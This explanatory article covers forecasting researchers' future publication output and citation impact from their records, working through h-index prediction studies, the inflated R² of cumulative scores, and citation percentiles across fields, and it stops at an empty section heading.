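# Forecasting a researcher's future output and impact from recent publications and citations

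## What a publication record is asked to forecast

Forecasting a researcher's future output and impact means using their recent papers and citations to estimate how much they will publish next and how much other researchers will use it. Hiring and promotion panels do this whenever they read a CV, and funders do it when they rank applicants. *Two h-Index Benchmarks for Evaluating the Publication Performance of Medical Informatics Researchers* (El Emam, Arbuckle and colleagues, 2012) reports that staff at the US National Institutes of Health have an electronic tool linked to publication metrics and use it for close-call decisions on individual grants. Most of the evidence on how well such forecasts work comes from bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and citations.

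Suppose a department has one post and two finalists, Ana and Ben, each with ten papers from the past five years. *The case for caution in predicting scientists' future impact* (Penner, Petersen and colleagues, 2013) calls a hire of this kind "a million-dollar bet on a young scientist's future success". The panel may want to predict how much each finalist will publish over the next five years, how often other authors will cite that new work, or whether either finalist will produce a breakthrough. A breakthrough here means a paper among the most cited in its field and year, say the top 1%.

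Output, citations and breakthroughs get harder to predict in that order. How many papers someone writes depends largely on working habits, collaborators, equipment and the customs of the field, which seldom change quickly. Citations depend on all of that and also on what many strangers choose to read, and they arrive late. Dong, Johnson and Chawla (2016), in *Can Scientific Impact Be Predicted?*, regard them as "fundamentally difficult to predict" because a few papers collect so many. A breakthrough is a single rare event, and early citations are a poor guide to it. *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (2013) reported that early and long-term citations are correlated for most papers, but not for the discoveries with the most citations in the long run. This ordering holds for forecasts a few years ahead. Over a whole career, even output becomes doubtful. Clauset (2021), in *Prediction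 and it limits for scientific discovery*, listed career-long productivity and the timing of a scientist's biggest discovery among the things that appear fundamentally unpredictable.

### The basic measures

A *publication record* is the set of papers a researcher has published by the date of the forecast, with the citations those papers have received by then. Ana and Ben have each published ten papers, with 190 citations for Ana's and 110 for Ben's.

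*Productivity* is the amount a researcher publishes in a fixed period. Ana and Ben have each published two papers a year, so they are equally productive if every paper counts as one. But Ben works in bigger teams, so he falls behind Ana if credit is split equally among coauthors, with each author of a four-author paper getting a quarter. Neither rule is wrong, but the choice can reverse a ranking, so a study has to state which rule it uses.

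*Citation impact* is how much other authors cite a researcher's papers, in total or per paper. Ana averages 19 citations a paper and Ben 11. Such counts are hard to interpret without a *citation window*, the time after publication during which citations count. A paper from 2021 might have 12 citations by the end of 2024 and 30 by the end of 2026; a three-year window, starting the year after publication, gives it 12. *Skewness of citation impact data and covariates of citation distributions* (Bornmann and Leydesdorff, 2016) uses three years as a compromise between fields where papers date quickly and fields where they date slowly, such as theoretical mathematics. *Academic collaborations and movements towards successful careers in physics* (2026) uses a ten-year window and excludes citations by a paper's own authors.

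The length of the citation window can change how researchers rank. *A sensitivity analysis of researchers' productivity rankings to the time of citation observation* (2018) ranked 789 experimental physicists by a productivity score that includes citations, and varied only the year in which the citations were counted. About 84% had a different percentile rank using the 2004 count than using the 2008 count, and 65% still did when the comparison was between 2007 and 2008, though some of these shifts were a single point. The problem is worse for a panel that looks at the last five years, because the most recent papers have had less than three years to collect citations.

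The *h-index* combines paper and citation counts into one number. In *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*, Hirsch gives a scientist an index of h if h of their papers have at least h citations each and the rest have no more than h each. Ben has eight papers with at least eight citations each, so his h is 8, while Ana's is 5.

| | Citations to each of ten papers | Mean | Median | h-index |
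|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 130, 22, 12, 9, 6, 5, 4, 2, 0, 0 | 19 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Ben | 18, 16, 14, 13, 12, 10, 9, 8, 6, 4 | 11 | 11 | 8 |

Ana's papers have a higher mean citation count than Ben's but a lower median, the value with half the papers above it and half below. One paper accounts for 68% of her citations, and without it her mean drops to 6.7. If the panel drew one paper by each researcher at random, Ana's would have more citations in only 30 of the 100 possible pairings.

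Ana's record is typical. Citations follow a *heavy-tailed distribution*, in which a few very large values make up much of the total. Among the 1.4 million articles from 2010 that Bornmann and Leydesdorff examined, the most-cited tenth received nearly half of all citations, and in the humanities the share was 68.5%. Smaller samples show the same pattern. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) covers 1,046 papers from a Brazilian computing conference. Their mean was 6.5 citations and their median was 2, and the top 1% of papers received 27% of all citations. In *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023), the mean after five years was 55 citations, which is above the 75th percentile.

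Which applicant has the better record then depends on what the panel wants. If it wants to know how the next paper will probably fare, the median is the better guide and Ben looks stronger. If it wants a breakthrough, Ana's big paper is the most interesting item in either file, and the median doesn't reflect it. Hirsch complained that a few "big hits" can inflate a citation total, particularly when the scientist was one of many co-authors, but he conceded that his own index underrates someone with a low h and a few seminal papers.

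### Base rates and regression to the mean

By definition, one paper in a hundred reaches the top 1%. If Ana writes ten papers in the next five years, and each is a random draw from her field, the chance that at least one gets there is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or a little under 10%. This is a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurs in a comparable group, before considering the individual. Perhaps her record justifies doubling the chance for each paper. Her chance of at least one breakthrough would then be about 18%, which is still much less likely than having none.

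*KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026), which describes a system for spotting promising new papers on large language models, gives a real example of the same arithmetic. Papers with an author already credited in the system's catalogue were about twice as likely as comparable papers to become early citation hits, but 91.4% of the hits had no such author. Authors outside the catalogue write so many more papers that they produce most of the hits, even though their papers become hits about half as often.

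*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of people selected for an extreme result to get a less extreme one when measured again. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) explains it with two exams. A student with an extremely high midterm mark will on average get a less extreme mark in the final, which does not mean the student has become less able. A mark depends on both ability and luck on the day, and whoever comes top has probably had some of both.

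The size of the effect depends on how closely the two measurements correlate. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* calculates it for the heights of parents and children. With a correlation of 0.5, parents who are one standard deviation above average (70.2 inches against 68.2) can expect children of 69.6 inches, which is half a standard deviation above average. The same calculation applies to papers. As an invented example, suppose researchers in some field average 10 papers in five years, the spread is the same in every period, and one five-year count correlates at 0.5 with the next. Someone with 18 papers is 8 above average, so the best guess for their next five years is 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 14.

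Panels shortlist from the top, so they will constantly see falls like the one from 18 to 14. They should expect such a fall even without a cause like complacency or too heavy a teaching load. They will be tempted to blame one of these, and either might be true of a new colleague.

*Scientific Misunderstanding*, a reply to Shiffrin and colleagues, stresses that regression to the mean is a fact about a group, so what one expects of a person depends on the group one puts that person in. If a researcher has 12 papers and colleagues average 8, the calculation above predicts a fall to 10. If the same researcher is compared with colleagues who average 16, it predicts a rise to 14. Someone therefore has to choose the comparison group and defend the choice, though this doesn't make the forecast arbitrary.

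### A group average and one person

Forecasters usually report their success as *explained variance*, or R², the share of the differences between people that a forecast accounts for, from 0 to 1. Suppose three researchers go on to publish 2, 6 and 10 papers. Predicting the average, 6, for all of them gives squared errors of 16, 0 and 16, which total 32. Predicting 4, 6 and 8 gives squared errors of 4, 0 and 4, which total 8. The second forecast reduces the total squared error by 24 out of 32, so its R² is 0.75, even though it is off by two papers for two of the three researchers.

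An R² can therefore make a forecast sound more accurate than it is for an individual. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the unexplained share of the variance, so an R² of 0.5 cuts it by 29%, and an R² of 0.2 by about 11%. Values near 0.2 are common in predictions about people's lives. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reviews a contest in which hundreds of teams used years of detailed data to predict six outcomes for families. The best entries reached an R² of about 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades, and no more than 0.06 for the other four. The predictions also bunched near the average, so they barely distinguished one person from another.

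A group's average output is easier to forecast than one person's output, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If a forecast typically misses one person's output by 4 papers, and the misses are independent, it will miss the average of 100 people by about 0.4. A funder awarding 100 fellowships can plan around that smaller error, but Ana and Ben's panel is making one appointment and faces the typical error of 4 papers.

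For over 50 years, the accepted picture of an academic career was that output rises quickly to an early peak and then slowly declines. This describes the average well, but many individual careers differ. Way, Morgan and colleagues (2016), in *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory*, fitted two joined straight lines to the yearly output of individual computer science professors in the US and Canada, and only about a fifth of them followed the accepted curve. *Universal productivity patterns in research careers* (2023) later found the pattern to be more common. It sorted careers into six shapes and found the classic rise and fall in 65% of senior researchers, but in far fewer young ones, many of whom may simply not have reached the decline. About a third of the senior group still followed other shapes, and a panel hiring a young researcher cannot tell from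 the average which shape that person's career will take.

### What citations measure

A citation shows that another author found a use for a paper, or at least a reason to mention it, but it does not directly measure the paper's quality. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) compared citation counts, adjusted for field and year, with experts' quality scores for 87,739 articles in the UK's national research assessment. The correlation was positive in all 34 fields, ranging from 0.1, which is very weak, to 0.5. Even at 0.5, citations account for only a quarter of the variation in scores. No field had a citation level above which every article was excellent.

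Research quality has several components. Citations probably reflect a paper's significance best, and it is unclear whether they are good indicators of its rigour or originality, according to *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?* (2022), which relies here on the overview by Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters (2019), *Citations, citation indicators, and research quality*. One study it gathers, covering four psychology journals, found almost no relation between citations and most details of how fully a paper reported its methods. Citations also correlate with things that have little to do with merit. In Bornmann and Leydesdorff's 2010 data, the tenth of papers with the longest reference lists received 16.8% of the citations. Evaluators prefer percentiles within a field because citation counts vary enormously by subject. El Emam and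 colleagues give ten-year averages of 24.57 citations per paper in molecular biology and genetics and 2.49 in computer science. A citation forecast predicts attention from other authors, and a panel that wants to judge rigour or originality will have to read the papers.

### From Lotka to the career databases

In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the entries for each author under the letters A and B in a ten-year index to *Chemical Abstracts*, and for each name in a history of physics. Bensman and Smolinsky (2016) reworked his figures in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*. Of 6,891 chemists, 57.9% had a single entry, and the number of authors with n entries fell roughly as 1/n². About a quarter as many had two entries as had one, and about a ninth as many had three. Lotka credited only the senior author of a joint paper. He also left authors with more than 30 entries out of his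 fit, which removed 17% of the chemistry papers, including the 346 entries of the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden. The law therefore describes most researchers, who publish little, but is a poor guide to the most prolific.

Hirsch's index followed in 2005, and it spread quickly because anyone with access to a citation database could look it up. He suggested that an h of 10 to 12 might be typical for tenure at a major research university, "with large error bars". He also warned that a single number gives only a rough approximation of a person, and that panels should remember this when making "life-changing decisions". Since then the data have grown far beyond what Lotka could count by hand. Clauset's examples include a study of 450,000 articles from the *Physical Review* journals, going back to 1893, and *Top performers and top journals* (2026) cites a study that follows 320,000 late-career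 scientists. Records on this scale let researchers check old forecasts against what people went on to do. In those checks, the h-index looked more predictable than it should have because it is a *cumulative measure*, which can rise over a career but never fall.

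## Choosing the quantity to forecast

Suppose the panel asks what Ben's h-index will be in five years. It is 8 now and cannot fall, so anyone who guesses "a few more than 8" will be roughly right without knowing anything about his future work. If the panel instead asks how often other authors will cite the papers he has yet to write, that count starts at zero, and his current h-index sets no minimum for it. Both questions are about his future impact, but a method that predicts his h-index very well can still be poor at predicting citations to his future papers.

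### One predictor and two kinds of target

Hirsch (2007), in *Does the h-index have predictive power?*, used the same records to forecast both researchers' cumulative impact and the impact of their future work alone. He thought a hiring committee would care about cumulative impact, since it might want to know which candidate will belong to the National Academy of Sciences in 20 years, and for that purpose further citations to old papers count. He argued that a funder should ignore those citations because it is paying for future research.

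His main sample was 50 physicists, mostly in condensed matter physics. He started from papers published in *Physical Review B* in 1985 that had 45 to 60 citations by the time of his study, and kept the authors whose first paper had appeared between 1978 and 1982. Everyone was therefore at about the same career stage. He then took each person's h-index after 12 years and checked how well it correlated with several later results. (For citations he used the square root of the total, because totals grow roughly with the square of time.)

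| Target | Correlation with h-index at year 12 | R² |
|---|---|---|
| h-index at year 24, all papers | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Citations by year 24, all papers | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| h-index of papers from years 13–24 only | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Citations to papers from years 13–24 only | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Number of papers in years 13–24 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

Every row uses the same people and the same predictor, but restricting the target to new work cuts the explained variance by more than half. In a second sample, of 27 physicists who became fellows of the American Physical Society in 1995, the correlations with new work over the next 12 years were lower still, at 0.54 for the h-index and 0.49 for citations. Hirsch attributed this to the fellows being at very different career stages.

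He also compared the h-index with other predictors. Mean citations per paper did worst, with a correlation of only 0.21 with citations to new work. Total citations had a correlation of 0.53, and the best combination of total citations and the h-index gave the total a slightly negative weight. So of two researchers with the same h-index, the one with fewer citations should do better in future. Hirsch again attributed this to co-authorship, since minor contributors to a famous paper are less likely to produce another. He may be right, but 50 people are too few to establish it. In a sample that size, the standard error of a correlation of 0.6 is about 0.09, which is larger than the gap between the h-index (0.60) and total citations (0.53). The drop from about 0.9 to about 0.6 is much harder to attribute to chance.

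### A formula for the future h-index

In 2012 Daniel Acuna, Stefano Allesina and Konrad Kording published a formula in *Nature* for predicting a scientist's h-index up to ten years ahead. According to The Transmitter's *Crystal ball*, they started with more than 38,000 biologists from academictree.org, a website that lists scientists' mentors and students, and matched them with citation records in the database Scopus. They analysed only 3,085 neuroscientists, 57 fruit fly (*Drosophila*) researchers and 151 evolutionary scientists, according to *Predicting the Future Success of Scientists*, an announcement from Northwestern University, the team's own institution.

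The formula has five inputs:

- the current h-index, h
- the number of papers, n, which enters as its square root
- the number of years since the first paper, y
- the number of different journals the person has published in, j
- the number of papers in five prominent journals, q (*Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*)

According to the blog post *Predicting h-index*, forecasts for the neuroscientists had a reported R² of 0.92 one year ahead, 0.67 at five years and 0.48 at ten.

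Acuna later supplied the full coefficients for *R/predict.r*, part of a package for the programming language R. The version for five years ahead is

h in five years = 3.997 + 1.578√n + 0.858h − 0.345y + 0.063j + 0.198q.

Suppose Ben is a neuroscientist who published his first paper five years ago and has ten papers in six journals, none of them among the five prominent journals. The formula gives him an h-index of 14.5 in five years. The one-year version gives 9.4, of which 7.7 is his present h-index multiplied by 0.967. Much of next year's value is therefore already known, so an R² of 0.92 is less impressive than it sounds. Ana, whose h-index is exactly 5, gets no valid forecast because the team fitted the equation to people with an h-index above 5 who were 5 to 12 years past their first paper.

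For forecasts ten years ahead, the coefficient on the current h-index falls to 0.478, while the coefficient on each paper in a prominent journal rises from 0.033 to 0.823. Kording suggested that publishing in many journals brings a scientist's work to separate groups of readers, and that papers in top journals draw attention to the scientist's other work. Both explanations are plausible, but a regression of this kind can't distinguish them from the possibility that stronger researchers tend to publish in many journals and in top ones anyway.

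The announcement recommended the formula for hiring, tenure and funding decisions, as a complement to peer judgement, and called it "more than twice as accurate" as the h-index for predicting future success. The neuroscience blog NeuroDojo (2012) objected that the formula predicts the h-index itself, so "success" here means a higher h-index. It also repeated a joke by Justin Kiggins that, according to the online calculator, his cat would have an h-index of 9 in 2022. A cat with no papers scores zero on all five inputs, which leaves only the constant in the ten-year equation, 8.734. Many people who used the calculator were probably also well outside the range the equation was meant for.

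*What's wrong with the predicting h-index paper* (2012), a statistician's critique on Simply Statistics, objected that neither the article nor the calculator reported a prediction error, so users could not tell how far off a forecast might be. With an R² of 0.67, the typical error is still 57% as large as the error from guessing the average for everyone. The critic also worried about overfitting, where an equation fits chance patterns in the sample and then does worse on new people. After the team replied, the critic thought the statistics were less flawed than they had first seemed, but still considered the data insufficient for a useful prediction.

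### The correlation built into a running total

A more basic problem with forecasting any cumulative score is that the score correlates with its own past, even when that past contains no information about what the researcher will do next. Penner, Pan and colleagues showed this in *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science* (2013).

To see this, imagine that each researcher's h-index rises every year by a random amount. The gains have the same average and the same variance, σ², for everyone, and each year's gain is independent of the others. No researcher is then better than another, and any differences in their past success are due to luck.

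The variances of independent quantities add up, so after t years the variance of the h-index is tσ², and after a further Δt years it is (t + Δt)σ². The later score is the earlier score plus the gains made in between. Since those gains have nothing to do with the earlier score, the covariance of the two scores, which measures how far they vary together, is just the variance of the earlier one, tσ². A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations:

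r = tσ² / √(tσ² × (t + Δt)σ²) = √(t / (t + Δt)).

Squaring the correlation gives R² = t / (t + Δt). The average gain and σ² drop out, so R² depends only on how long the career has lasted (t) and how far ahead the forecast is (Δt).

| Career age, t | Years ahead, Δt | r | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

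For researchers 20 years into their careers, a five-year forecast of a cumulative total can reach an R² of 0.80, normally an excellent result for a prediction about people, even if there are no underlying differences between the researchers. Under the same assumption, forecasts for researchers three years into their careers can't reach that R², so part of the apparent predictability of older scientists comes from the arithmetic of cumulative totals.

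These values give a rough benchmark for a forecast of a cumulative score. Hirsch's R² of 0.83 for the h-index at year 24 is well above the benchmark of 0.50 for t = 12 and Δt = 12. The 2012 formula only slightly exceeds its benchmark. Its sample ran from 5 to 12 years after the first paper, and at the midpoint of 8.5 years, the built-in correlation alone gives an R² of 0.89 at one year, 0.63 at five and 0.46 at ten. The reported values were 0.92, 0.67 and 0.48. This comparison is crude, because the sample mixed several career ages and left out everyone with a low h-index. The formula may still have contained information about individuals, but the published R² values can't establish that, since a population of identical researchers would have produced nearly the same values.

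### Mixing career ages

Combining researchers of different career ages inflates R² further. Suppose that in the same imaginary world, where everyone gains one point a year on average with a variance of one, half the researchers are 5 years into their careers and half are 25 years in. For forecasts ten years ahead, R² is 0.33 within the younger half and 0.71 within the older half, but 0.92 in a single regression on everyone. Most of the spread in scores in the combined group is between the two age groups, and predicting that the older group will still be ahead in ten years takes no skill. A panel comparing two applicants who are both five years into their careers would get an R² of only 0.33, even if the reported figure were 0.92.

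Real careers show the same inflation. In an earlier commentary, Penner and colleagues applied the 2012 formula to 100 assistant professors of physics, two from each of the top 50 US departments. With all career ages combined, the formula predicted reasonably well up to about six years ahead. Accuracy fell sharply when they separately analysed researchers one, two or three years after their first paper, and panels most need forecasts for such young researchers. They concluded that the predictive power came largely from combining the age groups.

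The longer study covered 762 scientists: 476 physicists, 236 biologists and 50 mathematicians. With career ages combined, the formula reached an R² of 0.75 for prominent physicists and 0.76 for prominent biologists even 15 years ahead. For biologists at a single career age, the R² ten years ahead was 0.63 from the third year and 0.73 from the fifth. Penner and colleagues regard these values as dangerously inflated. But 0.63 and 0.73 are well above the 0.23 and 0.33 that independent gains would give, so something carries over from one year to the next. It could be lasting differences between the scientists or continuing citations to their old papers, and an R² for the h-index cannot separate the two.

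### Scrambled careers

Penner and colleagues also tested the problem by building artificial careers from real data and checking whether they looked predictable. In the first test, they collected the yearly h-index gains of real physicists, 98% of which were below five points, and built each career by drawing gains from this collection at random. A high h-index therefore did not improve an artificial researcher's prospects of future gains. Yet regressing the later h-index on the earlier one gave very high R² values, much higher than the full formula achieved on real careers.

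In the second test, Penner and colleagues pooled the papers that 200 physicists had published in the same year of their careers and shuffled them at random, so that each physicist kept their real number of papers per year but got someone else's papers. They made 40,000 artificial careers this way, and R² was again high. This demonstration is slightly weaker than the first because a physicist who published ten papers a year still has ten after the shuffle, and a stable difference in output can help to predict an h-index. The test does rule out any contribution from some physicists writing better-cited papers than others.

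The same thing happens in stock markets. Penner and colleagues found, in 15 years of data on share indices in five countries, that the level of an index still correlated strongly with its level 100 days earlier, but the correlation between returns, the changes investors want to predict, quickly disappeared. Raj Kumar Pan, one of the team, explained this using a child's height in Nature's *Divinations of academic success may be flawed* (2013). If a child grows from 150 centimetres to 152 and then to 155, each height will correlate with the one before, even if the forecaster predicts growth badly.

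The obvious remedy is to forecast growth in the h-index instead of its future value. Penner and colleagues did this over a fixed period, fitting the equation separately at each career age. The explained variance dropped considerably for prominent scientists in all three fields. It was much lower still for assistant professors of physics, young biologists and graphene researchers, whose careers look more like those of ordinary applicants. Forecasts based on only one year of publishing were especially poor. The current h-index mattered much less than before, while the numbers of papers, journals and papers in top journals mattered more. Since the weights varied by field and career stage, no single set of coefficients is likely to work for everyone.

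*Predicting h-index* gives a small example of how a cumulative target can hide forecast error. Its author's h-index had been 12 two years earlier, and from that record the formula predicted 19. The actual figure was 17. The error of 2 is small relative to the total, but only the gain was uncertain, and the formula overestimated it by 40%, predicting 7 when the actual gain was 5.

Acuna accepted the criticism when *Nature* put it to him, but pointed out that his formula still predicted the future h-index better than the current h-index did, and committees were using the current h-index. He also said that the formula was a framework for building similar models, and he did not claim that it worked beyond mid-career neuroscientists. This is a fair defence of the formula against the current h-index, but a researcher's recent publication and citation rates are a harder comparison. The psychologist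 Miguel García-Pérez re-ran the model on careers in his own field and found that it predicted poorly (*Limited validity of equations to predict the future h index*, 2013). According to *Nature*, his calculations showed that assuming a researcher will keep publishing and being cited at the rate of the past few years works just as well as the formula. A more elaborate method should have to predict better than that assumption does.

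### Citations to old papers and to new ones

Forecasting the gain in h-index leaves out the points a researcher already has, but the gain can still come from new citations to old papers. Suppose Ana and Ben both stop publishing, and each of their existing papers gets two more citations a year. After five years, all ten papers on each list have at least ten citations, so both researchers have an h-index of 10, which is double Ana's starting value of 5. Schreiber's *How relevant is the predictive power of the h-index?* (2013) found this effect in real records, where growth in the h-index often depended for a long time on citations to rather old publications.

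Hirsch thinks a cumulative target suits hiring decisions. Penner and colleagues argue that if two candidates will reach the same h-index, a department should prefer the one who gets there through work done in the new job. That seems right for a department that wants to know what its salary and laboratory space will produce. A university mainly interested in the prestige of its staff might reasonably prefer the cumulative target.

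Mazloumian (2012), in *Predicting Scholars' Scientific Impact*, separated the two kinds of citation on a much larger scale, using Web of Science data on about 150,000 scientists. To avoid confusing people who share a name, he excluded every family name, such as Smith, that appeared with more than one set of initials. At many points in each career, he made separate forecasts of the citations that existing papers and future papers would receive over the next one to ten years.

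Mazloumian tried ten indicators, including the h-index, total citations, number of papers and mean citations per paper. The best single predictor was a scientist's current number of citations per year, and adding the other nine helped little. For papers already published, the forecast one year ahead had an R² of 0.80, and accuracy fell at longer horizons. For future papers, the indicators explained very little of the variance. Longer windows helped somewhat, because papers in a one-year window have hardly any time to attract citations, but future work was still "hardly predictable" with a ten-year window and all ten indicators. He concluded that citation indicators should not carry significant weight in judging academic potential.

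In support, he also quoted Hirsch as writing that past performance is "not predictive of future performance", but Hirsch wrote this only about mean citations per paper. Hirsch concluded nearly the opposite about the h-index, and recommended using it, with other criteria, to allocate research money.

The gap between old and new papers also appears in forecasts for single papers. Dong and colleagues predicted a researcher's h-index five years ahead with an R² of 0.92. They also predicted which papers would count towards it, and scored these predictions by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. The F1 was 0.99 for papers already published and 0.77 for new ones.

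### How predictable is new work?

Penner and colleagues found more continuity than Mazloumian did. They split each career into years 1–5, 6–10 and 11–15, and for each period counted only the papers published and citations received in it, so that no paper or citation was counted in two periods. Among prominent physicists, results in one period had a low but significant correlation with results in the next, and the correlation was similar for the number of papers, citations and the h-index. The middle period predicted the late one slightly better than the early period predicted the middle one, as one would expect if careers become more stable with time.

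They suggest that their choice of scientists may explain the disagreement. Their prominent physicists were 100 of the most cited authors in *Physical Review Letters* and 100 other prolific ones, with an average h-index of 56. This is a *survivor sample*, a data set containing only people who stayed long enough to be included, so it left out people whose work made little impact and who eventually left research. Mazloumian also required a minimum career length, but his sample could include many ordinary scientists. If the leading physicists have unusually steady careers, with large groups and reliable funding, their correlations are an upper limit for everyone else. Penner and colleagues found much smaller correlations among assistant professors and other young researchers, which fits this explanation.

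The explanation is still a conjecture, because selecting successful people can also lower a correlation, since they differ less from one another than members of the profession at large do. Hirsch's result adds to the doubt. His 50 physicists were less eminent, and some published nothing in their second 12 years, yet his correlation of 0.60 with new citations is the highest of the three studies.

Some of the difference probably comes from the methods. Hirsch compared people in one subfield at one career stage over 12 years, long enough for much of the luck of individual papers to average out. Penner and colleagues used five-year periods. Mazloumian combined all fields and career ages, and his statistical model gave each scientist a personal baseline, which may have absorbed some of the stable differences between people that the other two studies would have attributed to their past records.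 "Hardly predictable" may therefore be too pessimistic for a comparison between similar researchers over a long period. But Hirsch's R² of 0.36 comes from a small sample under favourable conditions, and a panel should not expect as much from five years of papers. Later studies that forecast new work directly are a better guide.

A forecaster can also avoid the overlap by choosing an outcome outside the citation record. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (2021) compared researchers' ranking by h-index with their ranking by scientific awards five years later. The average rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, fell from 0.32 for the h-index of 2004 to 0.24 for that of 2014. For a version of the index that divides credit among co-authors, the correlation was higher and fell less, from 0.36 to 0.33, which gives some support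 to Hirsch's suspicion about co-authorship. However, a prize given in 2015 may honour a discovery from 1995, so awards are a poor test of what someone will do next.

### Writing the forecast question

A forecast question for a panel or a funder should count only new work, over a fixed window, and compare people of the same career age. For Ana and Ben, it could be: "How many citations will each researcher's papers published from 2027 to 2031 receive in the three calendar years after the year of publication?" This would count citations from 2028 to 2030 for a 2027 paper, and from 2032 to 2034 for a 2031 paper. Their existing papers, including Ana's with 130 citations, can inform the forecast but don't count toward the result. The comparison group would be researchers in the same field whose first papers came out around the same time as theirs, and anyone in the group who stops publishing would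 stay in the count with a zero.

A panel choosing between two people mostly needs to know which will rank higher. Penner and colleagues therefore recommend judging forecasts by whether they put people in the right order, with a stated level of confidence, and dropping R². The citation counts needed to check the forecast for Ana and Ben will not be complete until the end of 2034. Anyone who wants to test a method sooner can take a set of records as they stood at the end of 2016, forecast the citations to papers published from 2017 to 2021, and check the ranking against counts that were complete by the end of 2024.

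## Comparing records across fields and years

A panel can compare Ana's 190 citations directly with Ben's 110 only if their papers come from the same field and have been out for equally long. In *Universality of citation distributions*, Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008) found that articles from 1999 averaged 38.7 citations in developmental biology and 5.7 in aerospace engineering. An article with 100 citations was about 50 times more common in developmental biology. Within haematology, older articles had more citations on average, with 41.1 for those from 1990, 30.6 for those from 1999 and 15.7 for those from 2004.

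Much of the difference in citation counts between fields comes from the length of reference lists, as Waltman and van Eck explain in *Field normalization of scientometric indicators* (2018). Papers tend to receive more citations in a field where authors cite 60 papers at a time than in one where they cite 15. This difference is unrelated to the papers' quality, so evaluators try to remove it before comparing researchers.

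### Calculating a citation percentile

One way to remove it is to replace a paper's citation count with its rank among comparable papers. Bibliometricians call these papers the *reference set*. It normally contains every paper of the same type from the same field and year, and the counts for all of them stop on the same date. If the set has N papers, and L of them (including the paper itself) have no more citations than the paper does, then

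citation percentile = 100 × L / N.

Ties in citation counts are common, especially at zero, and they complicate the calculation of percentiles. *An Evaluation of Percentile Measures of Citation Impact* (Bornmann and Williams, 2020) compares ways of treating ties, using an invented set of 21 papers.

| Citations | Papers with this count | % of papers at or below | % of papers below | Hazen percentile |
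|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 33.3 | 19.0 | 26.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 38.1 | 33.3 | 35.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 42.9 | 38.1 | 40.5 |
| 7 | 4 | 61.9 | 42.9 | 52.4 |
| 8 | 2 | 71.4 | 61.9 | 66.7 |
| 9 | 1 | 76.2 | 71.4 | 73.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 81.0 | 76.2 | 78.6 |
| 13 | 2 | 90.5 | 81.0 | 85.7 |
| 20 | 2 | 100.0 | 90.5 | 95.2 |

The "at or below" column uses the formula above. The Hazen percentile, which dates from 1914, is 100 × (i − 0.5) / N, where i is a paper's rank from least to most cited and tied papers share their average rank. The four papers with 7 citations hold ranks 10 to 13, so each gets a rank of 11.5 and a percentile of 52.4. The Hazen percentile is always halfway between the values in the other two columns.

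Bornmann and Williams prefer the "at or below" and "below" percentages because they are easy to interpret, whereas the 9.5 that Hazen's rule gives an uncited paper does not represent a share of papers. This is a good reason to use them for describing a single paper. But Hazen's rule has an advantage when a panel averages papers from several fields, because its percentiles average exactly 50 in every reference set. The "at or below" percentages in the table average 56.5, and this average rises as ties become more common. In a field where two-thirds of papers have no citations, an uncited paper would be at the 67th percentile by the "at or below" rule, at zero by the "below" rule and at the 33rd percentile by Hazen's.

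Ties can also lower an author's total percentile score when one of their papers gains a citation. *Percentile in Percentile* (2021) gives the example of a year with four papers, which have 0, 0, 1 and 2 citations. By the "below" rule, their percentiles are 0, 0, 50 and 75. If one researcher wrote both cited papers and the one with a single citation gains another, both papers are then at the 50th percentile, and the researcher's total falls from 125 to 100. With Hazen percentiles, the two papers go from 62.5 and 87.5 to 75 each, so the total stays at 150.

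Counting *top-decile papers*, the most-cited 10% of a field and year, requires a different treatment of ties. Waltman and Schreiber (2012), in *On the calculation of percentile-based bibliometric indicators*, imagine a field of 105 papers, of which 5 have 20 citations, 10 have 10 citations and 90 have none. The top decile should hold 10.5 papers, but including the ten tied papers makes it 14.3% of the field, and excluding them makes it 4.8%. They count the top 5 papers in full and divide the remaining 5.5 places equally among the ten tied papers, so that each counts as 0.55 of a top-decile paper. In real fields ties matter less, but their effect varies by field. For papers from 1999, with citations counted to the end of 2003, the top decile began at 39 citations in biochemistry and molecular biology and at 5 in mathematics. Exactly at the threshold were 0.4% of the biochemistry papers and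 3.6% of the mathematics papers.

Many papers also belong to more than one field. Of the 4.4 million articles from 2000 to 2005 that Bornmann and Williams examined, about 40% were in two or more subject categories. For articles in at least two categories, the percentiles differed by 7.8 points on average, and in the most extreme case by 82.9. InCites, a commercial evaluation tool, kept whichever percentile was best, which flatters papers with several labels. Bornmann and Williams propose an average weighted by the size of each category. In their example, a paper with 100 citations is at 98.5 in a category of 68 papers and at 90.8 in one of 411 papers, so its weighted percentile is

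(98.5 × 68 + 90.8 × 411) / (68 + 411) = 91.9.

The argument for weighting by field size is that outperforming half of 3,000 papers means more than outperforming half of 10. *Institutional cooperations in Austrian research* (2025) applies the same weighting to Hazen percentiles. However, the score of a paper written for a small specialty then depends mostly on a large neighbouring field, whose members may never have been its audience.

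### Three scores for one record

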